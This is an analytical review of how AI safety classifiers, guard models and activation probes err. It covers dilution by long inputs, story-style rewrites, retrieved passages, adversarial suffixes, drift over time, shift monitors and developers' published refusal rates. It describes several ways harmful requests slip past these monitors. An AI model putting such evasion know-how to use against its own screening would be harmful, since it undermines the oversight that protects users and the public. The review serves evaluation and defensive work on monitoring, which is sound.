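A reader can reproduce the 3.53% by hand, but only by giving missed attacks a weight of 2 instead of the stated 5:

- Ordinary requests: 50 × (0.3 + 0.0) = 15.0
- Security questions and conversations: 2 × (10.07 + 3.28) = 26.7
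- Missed attacks: 2 × (9.98 + 87.88 + 35.91 + 2.40 + 43.39) = 359.1

Dividing the total of 400.8 by the sum of the nine weights, 114, gives 3.52%. The difference from the published figure comes from rounding. Every other test error in the paper's main results fits the same weights. With the stated weight of 5, the attention probe would have a test error of 7.3% and the maximum probe 5.1%, which would reverse their order.

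An appendix gives results for an earlier version of the formula, in which missed attacks had a weight of 1. The appendix doesn't explain the discrepancy, and its scores fit a weight of 0.4 instead. In both sets of results, missed attacks have two-fifths of the weight that the paper states, which suggests a single mistake in either the calculation or the description. The paper also doesn't make clear which weights were used to set the thresholds.

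The ranking also depends on the long prompts. False positives on long ordinary requests account for 2.9 of the maximum probe's 4.5 points, because the formula weights them the same as false positives on short requests, no matter how rarely users send such long prompts. Without the two long strata, and with a weight of 2 for missed attacks, the maximum probe would score 3.0% and the attention probe 3.6%.

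Some of the nine rates are based on few items. The rates for harmless multi-turn conversations all match a total of 61, so the attention probe's 3.28% corresponds to two conversations. Its 87.88% matches missing 203 of 231 long attacks, but the paper's list of dataset sizes gives 1,718 long attacks. The researchers also report excluding 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because they overlapped with the training data, which would leave 436. If the total was 231 and the maximum probe caught every attack, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.3%.

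A probe's error rate also depends on the random starting point of its training. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. For the maximum probe, that version had a test error of 4.5%, compared with a median of 7.6% and a minimum of 2.2% across all 100 versions. The gap of one percentage point between the two probes is small by comparison.

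### Why a long input hides a short harmful passage

Suppose a probe flags a prompt when its average token score is above 0, and each of the 100 tokens in a harmful passage scores +5 while every other token scores −1. If the prompt also contains 100 harmless tokens, the average is +2 and the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same passage leaves the average at −0.999, so the probe misses it. The simplest probe in the Gemini study averages token scores this way, and it missed 99.13% of the long attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues describe the same weakness in probes that screen prompts about biological weapons (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). Their plain-average probe performed worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested.

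An attention probe learns to give relevant tokens more weight, but enough harmless tokens can still outweigh them. If each harmful token in the example has 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful passage has only a tenth of the total weight in the long prompt. The weighted average is then −0.4, so the probe does not flag the prompt.

Taking the maximum solves this problem because harmless tokens cannot lower it. But each extra token adds another chance of an accidental high score. Suppose that one harmless token in ten million scores above the threshold, independently of the others. A probe that takes the maximum would wrongly flag 0.01% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and about 9% of those with 900,000. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed no long attacks but flagged 82.14% of the long ordinary requests.

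A compromise is to average the scores over short stretches of text and take the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single stray token, and a harmful passage is averaged only with nearby text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues do this with a moving average that gives each new token half of the weight. In the Gemini study, a probe of this kind missed 1.73% of long attacks, but it wrongly flagged 13.55% of long ordinary requests and 46 of the 61 harmless security conversations. The design that the DeepMind researchers selected uses attention-weighted averages over ten tokens. It missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long ordinary requests. It still missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 8.58% of short attacks.

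The researchers also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts. It missed 1.34% of long attacks, compared with 87.88% for the version trained without long prompts. Its false positive rate rose from 0% to 1.17% on long ordinary requests and from 0.3% to 0.6% on short ones. The activations for long prompts did not fit in the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. The probe's test error of 2.38% was only slightly lower than the 2.50% to 2.64% of the three best probes trained on short prompts. One of those three came from AlphaEvolve, Google's system for automated program search. That search used some long prompts to compare designs, so its probe is a less clean example of one developed without them.

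The attention probe was among the best designs on public datasets whose training and test items came from the same source, with a median AUROC of 0.98. A conventional benchmark would therefore probably not have revealed its weakness.

Language models prompted to act as classifiers can also miss long attacks more often than short ones. In the researchers' tests, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of short attacks and 6.06% of long ones. Part of these differences may come from the harmful requests rather than the length, because the long attacks use different requests from the short ones.

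### Length and dilution in guard models

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) ran a more controlled experiment on 13 guard models. They took short harmful and harmless items from 17 benchmarks, either prompts alone or prompts with responses, and surrounded each with Wikipedia text to reach total lengths of 256 to 32,768 words. They seem to have drawn a separate sample of items for each length, so the items at different lengths are similar but may not be identical.

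| Classifier | Missed harm, 256 words | Missed harm, 32,768 words | False positives, 256 words | False positives, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 16.3% | 31.1% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 8.1% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 12.1% | 66.6% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 33.9% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.6% | 99.9% | 16.3% | 43.1% |

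The paper reports 15 sets of results, because the researchers scored two Qwen3Guard models twice, counting "controversial" once as a flag and once as a pass. Between the shortest and longest inputs, average sensitivity fell by 50 percentage points, while average specificity rose by 1.3. The paper's text describes the change in specificity as a fall, but the figures in its table average to a rise. Average specificity changed little because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. In 11 of the 15 sets the false positive rate fell, as it would if the operator had raised the threshold. It rose sharply for WildGuard and for one of NVIDIA's Nemotron guards, mostly because more than a third of their outputs at the longest length contained no readable verdict. The researchers counted each of these as an error, whether the item was harmful or harmless. An operator who treated unreadable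 verdicts as flags would miss fewer harmful items but still have the false alarms.

Padding an item makes the input longer and also makes the harmful part a smaller share of it. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues padded some inputs with copies of the harmful item instead of Wikipedia text. Average sensitivity across the 13 models fell from 85.4% to 67.5% with the copies and from 76.0% to 25.1% with the Wikipedia text. The harmful part's smaller share therefore explains most of the loss with Wikipedia text. The 18-point fall with the copies could come from length or from the unusual repetition. In a further test on six models, the researchers hid everything except the harmful item, and sensitivity rose from 47.8% to 70.2%.

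An operator can reduce dilution by splitting a long input into chunks and screening each one. Chunking, with settings adjusted for length, improved the six models' average result by 22%. However, each chunk adds another chance of a false alarm, just as each token does for a probe that uses the maximum score across tokens.

### Writing style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether the style of a chatbot's response affects how classifiers label it. They had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses as bullet points, as news reports and as stories. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time. The table shows the classifiers' error rates on the original responses and on the story versions.

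| Classifier | Missed harm | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

Three of the classifiers missed more harm and raised fewer false alarms, while Llama Guard 3 missed slightly less harm and raised slightly more false alarms. Each response changes a rate by two percentage points, so Llama Guard 3's extra false alarms are only three responses and could be chance. The HarmBench classifier's 12 extra misses are less likely to be chance. Bullet points changed no classifier's miss rate by more than two points. All four classifiers date from 2024, so the experiment doesn't show whether newer ones are less sensitive to style.

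### Retrieved documents

Many chatbots search for relevant documents and add them to the user's prompt before answering. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects screening by adding five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful prompts. The study ran three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models on the prompts with and without the passages. On average, the passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts and raised the miss rate by 7.3 percentage points. They affected Llama Guard 4 the most, changing 24% of its verdicts.

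On 1,569 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the passages changed about 14% of verdicts, and only a third of those changes made a correct verdict wrong. The false positive rate therefore fell by very roughly five percentage points, if the averages apply equally to all the models. As with padding and storytelling, the added text mostly changed verdicts to "safe".

For most of the models, one passage had almost as much effect as ten. This is hard to reconcile with the LongGuard results, where sensitivity kept falling on average as the harmful share shrank. One possible reason for the difference is that She and colleagues put the user's request at the end, after the word "Question", so the classifiers could locate it however many passages came before. LongGuard's harmful items had no such label.

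The researchers also tested the screening of responses. For each response, they changed only whether the prompt shown to the classifier included the documents. This changed 8.4% of the verdicts. The responses had no reference labels, so the researchers could not measure how much either error rate changed. In a manual check of 200 changed verdicts, 63.5% had gone from right to wrong. Of the same 200, 46.5% had gone from "safe" to "unsafe", so response screening did not show the same strong tilt towards "safe".

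### A different model or more turns

The same study compared eight language models' responses to the same harmful prompts. Adding documents changed Llama Guard 4's verdicts least often on responses written by Gemma 7B, but it changed gpt-oss-20B's verdicts most often on those responses. Replacing a chatbot's model may therefore change the error rates of its response classifier, even if the classifier stays the same. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on style because the eight models wrote different answers, some presumably more harmful than others.

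A probe reads the model's internal states, so replacing the model can affect the probe even when the prompt stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) compares unchanged probes on the same prompts before and after model updates. Measuring the false positive rate at the existing threshold, on harmless prompts that the operator trusts, revealed most of the damaging updates, but checking how well the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones missed most of them.

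There is less evidence about how the number of turns affects error rates. Fourteen of the 16 classifiers in the main Gemini results missed a larger share of multi-turn attacks than of short ones, but the multi-turn conversations were synthetic and used different requests from the short attacks. A cleaner experiment would spread one request over several messages without changing its meaning.

### From cause to real traffic

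If only the form of a request changes, and its correct label stays the same, a consistent change in verdicts must come from the form. But a rewrite usually changes several properties together, so it can be hard to tell which one affected the verdict. A story, for example, is likely to be longer than a list and to use different words. Some classifiers also give different verdicts on identical inputs, so a single changed verdict may not be due to the form.

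*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measures how often a prompted model's verdicts change when the written policy in its instructions is reworded without changing its meaning, and separately how often they change when the same input is rerun. For GPT-5.4-mini, rerunning changed 6.8% of verdicts, and rewording added only 1.1 percentage points. For a Gemini Flash model, rerunning changed 1.1% and rewording added 7.6 points. Rewording added nothing for the larger GPT-5.6 Sol.

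These figures don't show which error became more common, but Hu reports both rates for a similar test. Rewording the instructions cut Llama-3.1-8B's false positive rate on XSTest's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from 97% to 49% and raised its miss rate from 0% to 1%. Gemma-2-9B's false positive rate rose from 34% to 35%, and its miss rate stayed at 0%.

These experiments measure the size of an effect on the chosen items, but the error rate in real traffic also depends on the mix of forms, just as it depends on the mix of languages. The attention probe in the Gemini study would miss 10.8% of harmful prompts if 1% of them were long and the rest short, and 33.4% if 30% were long. The paper does not report the real share, which may also change over time because people who want to evade a classifier will favour whatever form it handles worst. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a test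 of seven classifiers on Chinese responses, finds that many of these weak points differ between classifiers.

Artificial text can also make the measured rates unrealistic. Chen and colleagues removed every Wikipedia passage that any of several guard models had flagged, to keep harmful text out of the padding. This makes the miss rates easier to interpret, but real documents contain passages that guard models wrongly flag, so false positives on long inputs are probably more common in practice than in this test.

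*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) shows that a threshold set on a benchmark can transfer badly to real conversations. The researchers set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful conversations in a synthetic benchmark, then ran the detectors on about 1,000 real chatbot conversations with 2 to 16 user messages each. They had used a keyword filter to exclude unsafe conversations from this sample. One detector wrongly flagged 11.6% of the sample, and 20.0% after the researchers reset its threshold on a paraphrased version of the benchmark. Two other detectors flagged none with either threshold, but this test doesn't measure how many harmful conversations they would miss, because the sample was meant to contain none.

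## Studies of classifiers as traffic changes over time

A classifier can get worse without anyone changing it, because users start to write about different things or find new ways to disguise harmful requests. Measuring this directly requires labelled text with dates. Such data is scarce for chatbot traffic, so most of the evidence comes from public comments, jailbreaks shared online, and streams of text in which researchers created the change themselves.

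### Earlier and later human comments

Xin and colleagues trained a small language model to recognise toxic posts in Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments from news sites. They trained it on earlier comments and tested it on 6,500 from 2017. They compared the two periods on seven measures, each with its own alarm level.

| Measure | Needs human labels? | Change | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
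| Difference in the text overall | No | 0.0775 | No |
| Classifier's average uncertainty | No | +0.0065 | No |
| Average toxicity score | No | −0.0007 | No |
| Share of comments predicted toxic | No | −0.0011 | No |
| Share of comments that attack an identity group | Yes | +0.0325 | Yes |
| Average identity-attack rating | Yes | +0.0313 | Yes |
| Missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | Yes | +0.0123 | Yes |

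Three of the seven measures raised an alarm, and all three need people to label the later comments. An operator could calculate the other four automatically.

The classifier still flagged about 53% of all comments in 2017 because it missed more toxic comments but wrongly flagged more harmless ones, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. About half of the 2017 comments were toxic. If half of the earlier ones were too, the published figures imply that the miss rate rose from 13.0% to 15.5% and the false positive rate from about 19% to 21.5%.

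Xin and colleagues conclude that monitoring the text as a whole is not enough, because harm can change within one group of comments. Their results support this, but the alarm levels also affect which changes are detected. The text measure compares short sequences of characters in the two periods and raises an alarm at 0.30. In a separate test, even a switch from ordinary toxic comments to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers, reached only 0.28. The alarm level for the share of identity attacks was 0.005, so a much smaller change could trigger it.

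The rise in identity attacks probably doesn't explain all of the extra misses. If identity attacks had replaced other toxic comments and nothing else had changed, the classifier would have had to miss identity attacks about 38 percentage points more often than the comments they replaced to produce the 1.23-point increase in missed comments. The paper doesn't give a miss rate for identity attacks, so readers can't check whether it did.

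The comments and their dates are real, but the mix of labels is artificial because Xin and colleagues sampled up to 5,000 comments for each combination of year and label. Their results therefore can't show how the prevalence of toxic comments changed.

### Retraining on recent comments

After an alarm, Xin and colleagues retrained the classifier on 800 recent labelled comments that it was likely to get wrong, including toxic comments with low scores and harmless ones with high scores. Sensitivity on the 2017 comments rose from 84.5% to 87.8%, compared with 85.0% after retraining on 800 randomly chosen comments. The false positive rate seems to have stayed at about 21%, although the paper's macro-F1 would fit a rate nearer 23%.

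Retraining may not account for all of the gain, because the researchers also chose a new threshold for each retrained classifier, using labelled comments they had set aside. The original classifier kept its old threshold. Testing it with a new one would show how much of the gain came from retraining.

The inconsistent figures noted earlier, which imply that a third of the test comments were toxic instead of half, are for the version retrained on randomly chosen comments. The toxic comments it missed are reported as 5.0% of all comments. This number is probably wrong, because the accuracy and macro-F1 in the same row fit a test set that was half toxic. The correct figure would then be about 7.5%, which would make random selection worse than the targeted method on this measure as well, although the paper reports it as better.

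The same inconsistency appears in the DynaHate results, where the random-selection row implies that 43% of the items were toxic and the other rows imply 55%. Targeted retraining raised sensitivity on DynaHate from 71.1% to 85.2%, but the paper's accuracy figures imply that the false positive rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%. A classifier with those error rates would be of little use to a moderator because it would flag most harmless comments.

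### Jailbreaks from 2023

The closest evidence on how chatbot traffic affects classifiers over time comes from *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which used 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. When a prompt classifier was trained on the first month of data and left unchanged, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

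The harmless requests are real ones with known dates, but Piet and colleagues reconstructed part of the jailbreak stream from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for prompts that worked. For each day, they sampled jailbreaks in proportion to their net votes and added a harmful request to any that lacked one. The jailbreaks that were popular on the site may differ from those people sent to chatbots. Old jailbreaks could also keep their votes, so the real mix may have changed faster than the sample did.

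Piet and colleagues also retrained the classifier every week on its own labels, with no new human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the miss rate over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, about as much as weekly retraining with human labels did. This method works when jailbreaks change gradually, because the classifier still recognises most of the new versions and can learn from them. If an entirely new kind of attack appears, the classifier will label it harmless and then train on that mistake.

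To find such attacks, the researchers separated the reusable jailbreak from the harmful request in a prompt. They combined the jailbreak with other requests known to be harmful and checked whether a chatbot answered them. At a false positive rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the weekly retrained classifier missed 0.2%. But the method caught some machine-generated attacks that the retrained classifier missed.

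The study assumes that attackers don't know about the classifier and don't write prompts to evade it. Attackers who test their prompts against a live classifier could raise its miss rate much faster.

### One guard model against newer threats

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard model on threats that emerged after its release. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, deployed the model on 30 March 2026 to screen requests and single exchanges. Over the next two months, the researchers built test sets for six new threats, mostly from customers' traffic.

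The paper gives both error rates for two of these threats, gambling and role-play. The March model missed 57% of requests for help with gambling and wrongly flagged 18% of harmless requests on the same subject. For role-play, where a user asks the chatbot to act as a character, the model missed less than 3% of harmful requests but wrongly flagged 67% of harmless ones. A lower threshold might have caught more of the gambling requests, but it would also have flagged more harmless role-play.

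The March model's F1 scores on the threats, in order of arrival, were 73, 22, 61, 52, 84 and 58, which is not a steady decline. The company selected the threats because its guard model handled them badly, so the scores don't measure how it performed on all traffic in those months. Some authors work for Sangfor, but they have released the test sets, so others can check the results.

Three of the six threats are new ways to disguise a request, such as rewriting it in classical Chinese, so they are examples of input shift. The other three are categories that the model's training didn't cover, and some may be closer to a policy shift. The model's lowest score, 22, was for misinformation about territorial sovereignty. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.9 on the same items, but they may not be harmful under its policy.

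*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B scored 64.8% on the public prompts and 24.1% on the new ones, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. The new prompts were also harder, because they hid the harm in context while the public ones were openly harmful, so the drop in scores combines the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty.

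Neither study tests one model at regular intervals. For AI outputs, we found no long published series in which researchers repeatedly test one fixed guard model on newer harms or newer models' responses. Companies may have private records of such tests.

### Comparing new scores with old ones

An operator without recent labels can still check whether the classifier's scores have changed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a standard method for this on four classifiers that screened prompts. The method stores the first 100 or 200 scores in the stream as a reference and compares them with the same number of recent scores. The window of recent scores moves forward by one with each new prompt.

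The monitor compares reference scores with recent scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each group at or below that score. The statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. For example, if 95% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are at or below 0.2, the statistic is at least 0.35. To set the alarm level, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams with no change, recorded the highest value of the statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

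Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks. Leong counted a run as a success if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of 800 runs. With the shorter window, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect the change. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on every changed stream, so the failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream.

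The delay depended on both the classifier and the type of change. For paraphrased requests, the monitor needed about 28 prompts with a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier and 86 with ShieldGemma. For prompts with adversarial suffixes, strings of characters that a computer search selects to fool a classifier, it needed 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with ShieldGemma.

Leong warns that the experiment measures detection of changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. The streams went from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a perfect classifier would have produced very different scores. A change in the share of harmful prompts can therefore raise an alarm even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

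The monitor can also miss the classifier's failures. Leong tested it on 22 adversarial prompts that had caused DeBERTa to give harmful requests low scores. These scores looked like those of ordinary harmless prompts, and the monitor failed to detect the attack in 38 of 40 runs. The test reused the same 22 prompts, so it can't give a general failure rate. Still, a monitor that uses only a classifier's scores tends to miss attacks that succeed against that classifier.

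Leong calibrated the monitor for DeBERTa on prompts from one dataset, then ran it on harmless prompts from several sources, including creative writing, code and longer conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative sample of the mixed prompts lowered it to 2.6%.

Even this mixture may have been too easy, because Leong removed any prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, which excluded 62% of the creative-writing prompts. A live monitor would also receive prompts that score this high.

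Small changes are harder to detect than the abrupt ones in the main test. In a simulation with streams of 5,000 prompts, the monitor detected at least 80% of changes only when the new kind of prompt made up 20% or more of the traffic. A method that adds up small differences over time detected a change when the new kind made up 4%, after about 930 prompts. However, its false alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic was close to 100% in one run and 6.6% in another.

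### Separate error estimates for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts

An operator can't tell from a change in scores which kind of error has become more common. Sandoval and Topcu try to estimate the errors directly with a method called Regime-Conditional Verification, which adds two small probes that read the internal state of an existing classifier. One probe estimates the chance that a "safe" verdict has missed harm, and the other estimates the chance that an "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm.

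A single estimator for both verdicts would give misleading probabilities. Suppose it gives the same score to 1,000 exchanges. The classifier called 950 of them safe and was right about 98% of those. It called the other 50 unsafe and was right about 70% of those. The best single estimate for this score is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%

That figure is nearly right for "safe" verdicts but about 27 percentage points too high for "unsafe" verdicts. The error is largest for the rarer verdict, which is "unsafe" in most traffic.

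Converting a shared probe's scores into probabilities separately for each verdict solves only part of the problem, because the probe still uses the same features for both verdicts, and the signs of missed harm may differ from the signs of a false alarm. The researchers tested this by reversing any verdict to which the probes assigned more than a 50% probability of being wrong. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the corrected verdicts matched the reference labels more often with separate probes in all 60 paired comparisons.

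Correction can reduce the number of harmful exchanges a classifier misses while either raising or lowering its false positive rate. On one dataset, it caught 70% of the harmful exchanges that Llama Guard 3 had missed, but raised the false positive rate from 4.9% to 8.0%. On the same dataset, it caught 38% of those that WildGuard had missed and lowered the false positive rate from 12.0% to 6.7%.

These gains depend on the reference labels, which GPT-5-Nano produced by applying a written policy. When the researchers compared the corrected verdicts with human labels, correction improved agreement in four of the six combinations of classifier and dataset and reduced it in the other two. For WildGuard on its own dataset, agreement fell from 98.7% to 95.7%. The probes had learned to match the GPT-5-Nano labels, even where people would disagree with them.

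### Monitoring unlabelled traffic

Once trained on labelled examples, the probes can estimate errors on new traffic without labels. Suppose the classifier calls 9,000 of 10,000 exchanges safe, and the average estimated chance of error for these is 1%. That suggests the classifier missed 90 harmful exchanges. If the average for the 1,000 "unsafe" verdicts is 20%, about 800 of those flags are correct. The estimated sensitivity is then 800 / 890, or about 90%.

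This works only while the probes' estimates are accurate for current traffic, and drift can make them inaccurate. Sandoval and Topcu therefore use the estimates to trigger an alarm, after which people label a sample. Their monitor counts how often the estimates cross set thresholds, separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, and raises an alarm when a count stays above its usual level. It tracks both verdicts because counting only blocked exchanges would miss the harmful ones that the classifier passes.

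The researchers tested the monitor with Llama Guard 3 by gradually adding exchanges from one of ten harm categories that the probes had never seen. After 2,000 ordinary exchanges, the new category's share rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the new category's share had reached a median of 11.5%. By then, about 7,300 exchanges had arrived since the rise began, roughly 420 of them from the new category.

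The monitor also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 streams with no change. A version of the score comparison that Leong tested did almost as well on the same changes without probes. It detected all 100, at a median share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms in the 90 unchanged streams. The probes' main advantage is that they show which verdicts are probably wrong, and the operator can retrain them.

In all ten categories, the errors were mainly missed harm. To test the opposite error, Sandoval and Topcu had to collect harmless exchanges that Llama Guard blocks and add them to the stream. The monitor detected the change in all 20 runs. Sangfor's role-play results suggest that new kinds of harmless request can also be wrongly blocked in live traffic.

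### Repair after an alarm

After each alarm, Sandoval and Topcu labelled up to four batches of 300 exchanges to retrain the probes, plus another 300 to check the result. They accepted the new probes if, compared with before the change, sensitivity was no more than 5 percentage points lower and the false positive rate no more than 5 points higher. Retraining met this standard in 79 of 100 episodes, 64 of them with the first batch. The median number of labels used was 600.

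"Repaired" can mean a small improvement or none. Sensitivity rose in 44 of the 79 episodes, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, and the median change was a gain of 1.4 points. In the 35 episodes where sensitivity did not rise, the old probes would also have met the sensitivity standard.

The checks were also imprecise. With 300 labels, each measured sensitivity had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, so chance could decide whether an episode passed. The researchers had recorded one episode as a failure, but the retrained probes passed on a much larger test set.

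The researchers also tested five sequences of changes. After each repair, they added the new kind of harm to the monitor's baseline of normal traffic. Two of the sequences ended with a new harm category that never raised an alarm, because the baseline by then included many suspicious verdicts. Without an alarm, nobody labels a sample, so the operator would not learn whether the new category was causing errors.

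### Changes inside the system

Updating a language model can disrupt classifiers other than the activation probes discussed earlier. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested classifiers that read a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. In simulated updates, the classifiers failed abruptly once the embeddings had shifted by about 1% to 2%, and their confidence was no longer a reliable guide to which verdicts were correct. The paper recommends retraining such classifiers with every model update.

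An operator who uses a hosted moderation service may not know that the provider has updated it. In 2023, researchers reported that scores from the Perspective API, a Google service that rates the toxicity of comments, had changed without notice. Such a change can make measurements from different dates impossible to compare, even if they used the same service and the same texts.

It can also affect reference labels that come from an automated score, like those in RealToxicityPrompts. Rescoring the texts with a newer version of the scorer could change a classifier's measured error rates, as moving the cut-off did.

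Operators can detect changes in a hosted service by sending it the same texts at regular intervals. Because the texts don't change, a lasting difference in scores that is larger than the variation between repeated runs must come from the service. If the texts have reference labels, operators can also see whether misses or false alarms have increased. But the method won't detect new kinds of harmful request, because the test set contains only old ones.

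Probes like those of Sandoval and Topcu are not an option for most hosted services, because they need access to the classifier's internal state. When given only Llama Guard's confidence score, the probes caught 22% of the missed harm on one dataset, down from 70%. Llama Guard had labeled much of the missed harm "safe" with high confidence, so the score contained little sign of the error.

### Natural and simulated drift

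Simulations are useful for testing a monitor because the researcher knows when the change begins, can measure the delay before an alarm, and can repeat the experiment many times. The researcher can also measure the false alarm rate by running the monitor on simulated streams with no change. Real traffic with recorded dates provides only one history, usually with no clear point at which the change began.

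But the simulated changes were much larger than those in the dated comments. Leong's streams switched from harmless to mostly harmful prompts in a single step, and Sandoval and Topcu's new category grew to 30% of traffic. In Civil Comments, both error rates rose by only two or three points, and none of the four automatic measures raised an alarm. Xin and colleagues did not try a full comparison of score distributions, so Leong's monitor might have detected the change, but its success on abrupt changes is weak evidence that it would have.

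In real traffic, new topics, new wording and a different mix of users can also arrive together, and each can affect the two error rates differently. Sandoval and Topcu added one harm category at a time to a fixed background, and they acknowledge that their method is untested on drift in a live system.

Even the studies that use dated inputs only partly reflect natural traffic. Xin and colleagues fixed the share of toxic comments, Piet and colleagues reconstructed part of their jailbreak stream from votes, and Ming and colleagues selected threats that had already caused trouble. None of these studies shows how often an ordinary chatbot's classifier gets worse, or by how much in a typical month. To find out, researchers would need to run one fixed classifier on dated samples of real exchanges, including the AI's responses, and have people label flagged and unflagged exchanges from every period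 under the same policy.

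## What developers report about classifiers in use

Anthropic has dated records of its own traffic, and since 2025 it has published several figures on how often its classifiers interrupt users. Three of them, in chronological order, are 0.38%, 0.05% and "less than 5%". Each figure counts something different, so together they don't show whether screening became more or less precise.

### From 0.38% to under 5%

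*Constitutional Classifiers*, the first-generation paper, reports that Claude refused 0.38 percentage points more conversations with the classifiers running than without them. According to Anthropic's announcement of the paper, the sample was 5,000 randomly selected conversations, so the difference amounts to about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, which means the data fit no increase about as well as they fit one twice as large. The figure also excludes conversations that the classifiers flagged but Claude would have refused anyway.

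Cunningham and colleagues tested their second-generation system in a shadow deployment, meaning that it screened live traffic but its verdicts didn't affect users. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes this as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and as an 87% drop from the first generation. But the 0.05% covers all flagged queries, including harmful ones, and the 87% comes from comparing this share of queries with the first generation's figure, which was an increase across conversations.

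The paper also reports a production refusal rate of 0.073% for its own version of the first-generation design. The drop from that rate is about 32%. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. These systems guarded different Claude models, so part of the variation may come from differences in traffic. The researchers had set the thresholds for the first-generation design and one of the intermediate designs the same way, to flag 0.1% of the WildChat conversations. On production traffic, both flagged less than 0.1%, but the first-generation design flagged almost twice as much as the intermediate one.

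The third figure comes from Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June 2026. Anthropic reported that the safeguards trigger a fallback to a weaker model in less than 5% of sessions, based on "early data". Because the post came out on launch day, the sessions presumably came from testing or early-access customers, who may use the model differently from the public.

| Figure | What it counts | Denominator | What the system screened for |
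|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (February 2025) | Extra refusals with classifiers running | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Chemical weapons |
| 0.05% (December 2025) | Flagged queries | One month of queries to Sonnet 4.5 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Under 5% (June 2026) | Sessions with at least one fallback | Early Fable 5 sessions | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities |

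The change from queries to sessions could account for a hundredfold difference without any change in the classifier. If a classifier flagged 0.05% of queries at random, the share of 100-query sessions with at least one flag would be

1 − 0.9995^100 = 4.9%

Flags in real use tend to cluster, because a user who asks one question about viruses will probably ask another. Fable 5's classifiers cover far more subjects than the earlier system did, so they almost certainly flag a larger share of queries, though the published figures don't show how much larger.

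### What a flag rate proves

A flag rate is still useful, because it puts a ceiling on the false positive rate. Wrongful flags cannot outnumber all flags, so if π is the prevalence of harm,

false positive rate ≤ flag rate / (1 − π)

When harm is rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so the ceiling is almost exactly the flag rate. The flag rate does not limit sensitivity as tightly. Suppose a system flags 500 of one million queries (0.05%), and 100 of the million are harmful. The flag rate is the same in each row of this table.

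| Harmful queries caught | Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 0.050% | 0% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 0.045% | 10% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 0.040% | 20% |

The false positive rate hardly varies, but the system could be catching anywhere from none to all of the harm. Even in the best case, four-fifths of its flags are false positives.

A low flag rate can also mean that a classifier is missing harmful queries. If 1,000 of the million queries were harmful, a classifier that flagged 500 could catch at most half of them.

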